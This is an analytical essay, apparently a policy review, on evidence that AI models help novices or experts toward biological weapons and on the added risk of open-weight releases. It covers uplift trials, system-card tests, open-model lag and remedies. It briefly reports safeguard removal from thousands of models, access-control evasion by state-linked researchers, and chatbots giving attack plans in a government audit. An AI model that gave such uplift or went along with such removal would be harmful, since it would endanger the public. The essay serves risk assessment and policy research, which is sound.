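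The trial found no evidence that AI helped people finish, but so few finished that it is also weak evidence that AI was useless. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the much lower rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' expected ratio of 2.25. The forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed, but the trial cannot rule out that they were right about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

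The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the best interpretation is probably that AI helped modestly.

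Models that outscored virologists on written tests helped beginners little in the lab, perhaps partly because the beginners used them poorly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells is an obvious thing to ask about, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, so more prompting alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

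The models also often gave participants incorrect advice, according to a review of their conversations by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, described in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Some of the errors concerned which materials to use for assembling DNA, the one task where the AI group did worse. Models from 2026 gave better advice. If bad advice held the AI group back, newer models might help novices more than those in the trial did, though they won't improve a beginner's manual skill.

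The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. But they had only four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, and they were paid by the hour. Nobody knows how their persistence compares with that of someone intent on killing people.

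Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to METR, so the models tested were already out of date when the results came out. METR proposes a new trial about every six months and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, a small sum for the companies involved.

The other laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had only ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience in biology. They attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. Three of the five people with an AI model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.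 After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded, compared with either two or three without; the paper gives conflicting figures for the group without AI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues treated the study as a pilot, and its observations are more useful than its numbers. In rehearsals, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

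### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic also tests whether its models help people who already know biology, and publishes the results in system cards, the technical reports on its models. In 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview by asking biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the 10 using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet.

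Nobody produced a complete plan, and the average number of errors was well above 1.8, Anthropic's threshold for notable capability. Results from groups this small can also be misleading. Biologists using the still older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors without a human, so it's unclear whether the biologists added much.

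In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so the grades reflect the quality of the plans more than the model's contribution.

Anthropic's findings on later models are less reassuring. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not substantially help with new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. None gave it a 4, which would mean that its advice matched that of a world-leading specialist.

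These ratings come from very few people. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that the human tests of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Two of those three found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third rated it 0, so their average rating is not very informative.

To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired each of five biologists with a specialist in using AI and asked each team to devise a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to prove much, and no team worked without AI for comparison. Still,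 AI seems to have helped trained people work outside their own field, which is a different kind of uplift from teaching a beginner to handle a pipette.

### How much protection does tacit knowledge give?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that an AI tutor can get around the need for tacit knowledge. She argues that however detailed its instructions are, a person without the relevant background cannot tell when they are wrong or how to adapt them to different equipment. Anthropic's own testing of Mythos 5.1 supports this. The model tended to offer over-optimistic plans and revise them when challenged, so users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that making an agent is only an early stage, and that each later stage of building a weapon requires different skills.

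In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from SecureBio's side that the phrase “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that diagnosing such failures is a real barrier for novices, but they believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Those skills are not rare, since American universities alone award about 131,500 degrees a year in biology and related subjects.

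The Active Site trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. That fits what Jia and colleagues say about basic skills. But fewer than one in five people in either group managed each of the next two core tasks, and failing any core task would end a real project. Sandberg and Nelson's finding that the hardest step matters most applies here, and the two sides disagree about which skills that step requires.

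Better models may well remove the skill barrier if it lies in choosing the right materials and methods, as the review by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests. They may not if it lies in years of practice or a team that works well together, at least while humans do the hands-on work. Nobody has settled this by repeating the trial with late-2026 models. Until someone does, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do now, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical cases are no substitute because they all predate AI tutors.

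Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* is sceptical for a different reason. It argues that the people who know the risks best work in laboratories and government agencies and seldom write in public, while advocacy groups have incentives to stress the worst case, so people in public debate treat AI-enabled weapons as more imminent than practitioners do. That may be true, but outsiders can hardly check what practitioners think if they seldom publish.

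### Novices or experts?

Most published trials recruit novices because the popular fear is of an untrained person acting alone. There is a good argument that experts matter more. They know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they can exploit a new model's abilities before beginners can. A government or company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would therefore learn of the danger late.

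The case for watching novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every biologist with a PhD, and that, as Righetti estimated, a biologist is about 30 times as likely as a novice to try to make a virus. Novices would then make about 33 times as many attempts as biologists. If biologists succeeded 10 percent of the time and novices 0.1 percent, biologists would still account for three-quarters of the successes. If AI raised the novices' rate to 1 percent without changing the biologists', novices would account for more than three-quarters of them. A trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly not detect that increase in the novices' rate.

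People with some training may be the most worrying group, since they outnumber specialists and need less help than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, much as the microbiologists did in the crop exercise. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for risky biological research. Such research does not necessarily mean that they were trying to make a weapon, but they already had the training that the novices in the trials lacked.

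Neither of the two laboratory trials included experts. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now, and expects them to be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to create something new rather than follow an established procedure. The trials would also need closer oversight, because a successful participant might discover something dangerous.

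## Why the debate turns on open-weight models

When a trial shows that a model gives beginners too much help, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards, close suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. A company that has published the weights can do none of this to copies people have already downloaded.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists what sets open-weight models apart. More people can get them, customize them and run them on their own machines, which accounts for much of their popularity. But the developer cannot take a model back after release, or see or moderate what people do with it. Users can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into a model. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Casper counted about 7,000 published models that had been modified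 to remove their safeguards.

The loss of monitoring already causes harm. Casper reports that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because these models work offline, without moderation.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and disrupted five cases of risky biological research by monitoring how customers used Claude. This protection is incomplete, since Anthropic also admitted that researchers linked to hostile states "routinely evade our access controls". But if the customers in those five cases had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no record to investigate.

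### A pool that only grows

According to the democratization argument, this loss of control can grow but can't be reversed. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) share Amodei's fear that AI could give people who want to cause mass casualties the skill to do so. If open-weight models do this, each release adds to the number of capable people, and no later decision can undo the increase.

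Under the formula for many possible attackers, expected attacks add up for as long as a dangerous model stays available. Suppose a model gives another million people the ability to attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and a 10 percent chance of succeeding if they try. If the model is closed and its developer fixes the problem after six months, it adds 0.05 expected successful attacks. If the weights are public, the release is permanent, and the model adds 0.1 every year, or one over a decade, 20 times as many.

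Better defences could still lower everyone's chance of success after a model's weights are released, so calling the effect "permanent" is slightly too strong. But those defences would have to come from outside the model. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported finding no satisfactory response to what it called "extreme democratization". It said that safeguards on models are brittle, that open models are only slightly behind closed ones, and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. The paper also said that AI did not yet seem to let small groups threaten the survival of society.

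### The marginal-risk reply

Kapoor and colleagues answered arguments like this one by asking how much risk a release adds. A model that explains something dangerous has not increased the danger much if a search engine explains it equally well. They called the added risk "marginal risk" and proposed measuring it by first establishing how much risk and how much defence exist without the model. They reviewed the research on misuse and found that most studies had not made this comparison. In several biology studies, researchers had shown that a chatbot would give alarming information but had not checked whether the same information was online.

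They also pointed out that information is only one part of an attack. An attacker must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, and he can fail at any of these steps regardless of what the chatbot told him.

This was a good criticism in 2024, and uplift trials with an internet-only group are the right response to it. The Active Site trial found no clear advantage from mid-2025 models, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' caution. But marginal risk is measured at a particular time, so a finding that one model adds little doesn't show how much a better model released a year later would add.

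Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large change. Suppose each release increases the number of people able to carry out an attack by 5 percent. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet after 15 releases the number has more than doubled. Comparing each model with the world before AI overstates the newest release's effect, because it includes what earlier releases already made possible. James Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish.

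The baseline for judging the risk an open model adds should also include closed models. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November 2026 audit in which US government investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An open model may therefore add little to the help that hosted chatbots already provide with bombings and attacks on the power grid.

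Biology is different because some companies withhold their models' strongest abilities. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not offer protein design and some other research biology for general use in its most capable model. An open model with the same abilities would therefore carry a large marginal risk, and that risk grows as companies guard their closed models better.

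### How much warning defenders get

Closed models usually reach a new ability first, so they give some warning of what people will later be able to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

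Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would disappear in about eleven months, but this isn't a safe forecast because each new closed model widens the gap again.

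A figure for biology is harder to find, but one comparison gives a rough idea. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed model o3 on practical biology questions. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier. Leading Chinese open models did about as well. This was a single written test, and it may have been too easy to reveal a larger gap, because the best models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

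A few months is long enough to fix many software flaws but much too short to develop most biological defences, since even the COVID-19 vaccines took about a year. It may also be too short to find out whether a danger exists. By the time Active Site published its results, open models had probably caught up with the ones it tested.

The earliest warning came from a closed developer, Anthropic, which tested one of its models in 2025 and could no longer rule out that it would significantly help relatively ordinary people make and use biological weapons. A researcher who had led similar testing at OpenAI asked in Lawfare whether the world was ready for such abilities to become commonplace, perhaps without safeguards. By every estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, open models reached that general level many months ago. No biological catastrophe has followed, but this is only mildly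 reassuring, because a year or two without one would be likely even if Righetti's estimate of a 1 percent yearly risk is right.

### A trial run in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has tested the fear of open release more directly. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argued that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since crossed the same threshold in hacking ability, but that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought a leak of Mythos would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

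Lambert largely stood by this at the end of October, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities, but he admitted he was nervous and said he was not a cybersecurity expert. His comparison may also overrate GLM-5.3. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates GLM-5.3's release to August, only about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is longer.

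Still, if a prediction of disaster is good, a disaster should eventually follow, and Lambert is right to hold people to their predictions. The evidence applies only partly to biology, because software companies can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, and nobody can do that for human immune systems.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has happened and work out what caused it. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper and Juelich wrote with several colleagues, applied this method to AI developers, distributors and governments. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible.

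In Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper says he expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This is a modest prediction, since it mainly rules out closed models with good safeguards. But it implies that a government could monitor every closed model perfectly and still miss an attack that used an open-weight model.

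In their pre-mortem, Casper and his colleagues count a terrorist incident as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. An attack could exceed them and still be thousands of times smaller than the million-casualty event Rees had in mind, so the pre-mortem's prediction could come true without confirming the stronger form of the claim that destruction is being democratized.

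Open models may well matter first in smaller attacks. War on the Rocks expects freely available models to drive many of the dangers that non-state groups pose short of threatening civilization. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with much of it in propaganda and recruitment.

### What restriction would cost

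Open weights have large benefits, which a count of possible attackers leaves out. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that open weights let independent researchers study and stress-test AI systems directly, without a company's permission.

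Open-weight models may also help defenders. Lambert thinks they provide some balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. Zhang is doubtful, because a defender has to guard every route and an attacker needs only one to succeed. He also cites early polling in which experts expected attackers to have the advantage in the short term. The case for openness is weaker in biology, because a company could give vetted vaccine researchers access to a closed model.

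The most serious objection to restriction is that it concentrates power. If only a few companies and governments may hold the best models, everyone else depends on their good behaviour. Mozilla compares this with the early web, when one company tried to own "the front door". Bostrom's surveillance system raises a similar worry, because it would be built to stop mass murderers but could end up protecting despots.

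Even some people who want strict control of AI worry that centralizing it could lock in a bad regime. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect open release of highly capable models to "drastically increase" the risk from malicious actors. But they rate a centralized American AI project as high in lock-in risk, though low in misuse risk. They rate today's light regulation high for misuse and medium for lock-in. They prefer an internationally coordinated halt, which they rate low for misuse and medium for lock-in, though they concede it would be difficult to achieve.

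Open weights only partly protect against concentrated power. Training a leading model is expensive, so the public depends on a few developers to keep giving their models away. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. People can use and modify these models but can't easily build their successors.

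Views on releasing open-weight models also depend on what other risks people fear. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* weighs the costs and benefits of open models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, but its main concern is AI systems taking over from humans. Someone who shares that priority might accept more risk of terrorism if open models made research on controlling AI much easier, while someone who thinks takeover is unlikely would have little reason to.

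### Comparing the remedies

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. Casper says this makes models about ten times as resistant to tampering, but a determined user can still overcome that resistance. Filtering is attractive because its protection stays with the model when people download it. However, it may also remove knowledge that honest biologists want, and developers elsewhere can decline to filter.

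Testing before release is essential for open models because developers cannot recall the weights once they are public. But the results are easy to misread. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Zhang argues that part of the problem is vagueness about whom a test represents. He proposes that researchers describe the imagined attacker in advance by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Active Site's participants, for example, had a well-equipped laboratory but little prior knowledge and only eight weeks. Their results therefore provide little evidence of what a trained team could do in a year. Zhang's scheme would make such limits obvious, although a developer could not learn from it how many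 people of each kind exist.

Testing also depends on developers' willingness to do it. Transformer reports that one company tested an open model against its internal standards, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without comparable evaluations. To address this problem, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer would earn wider release by demonstrating safety. A model could start out restricted and become open later, once defences had improved.

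Other defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity, which obstructs one of the physical steps that Kapoor and colleagues emphasized. The effectiveness of screening depends on its coverage, and its software has to keep up with AI tools for biological design. Screening also would not stop an attack that needs no made-to-order DNA.

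Stronger public health would limit the damage after an attack. Owens describes an August 2026 RAND report that also treats it as a deterrent, presumably because a weapon that would fail is less tempting. Stronger public health is one of nine measures in the report, which also recommends limiting access to the most dangerous biological datasets while letting legitimate scientists use them. Better disease detection and faster vaccines would save lives in natural outbreaks even if no attack came. But Generous and colleagues note a deep reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never appear, and Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

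Screening and public health deserve priority for open-weight models because they still work after a harmful release. Filtering and testing can provide time to build these defenses.

### What the law does

Current rules mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks, and the EU's AI Act requires documentation. The EU exempts many open-source models from some of these documentation requirements, but not models it classes as posing systemic risk. Zhang finds that governments have largely required transparency about biological, chemical and similar dangers and left the technical safeguards to companies.

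US federal officials consult with AI companies about risks on a voluntary basis. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Zhang notes that American and British government bodies have recognized restricting open release as one of the strongest available safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. *Beyond the Binary* also found no commonly adopted standard across the EU, the United States, China and Britain.

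A national ban on publishing weights would have limited reach. According to Raschka's figures, the best American open model is nearly three months behind the best Chinese one. If the United States had stopped its own companies from publishing weights, the most capable model available for download would have been the same.
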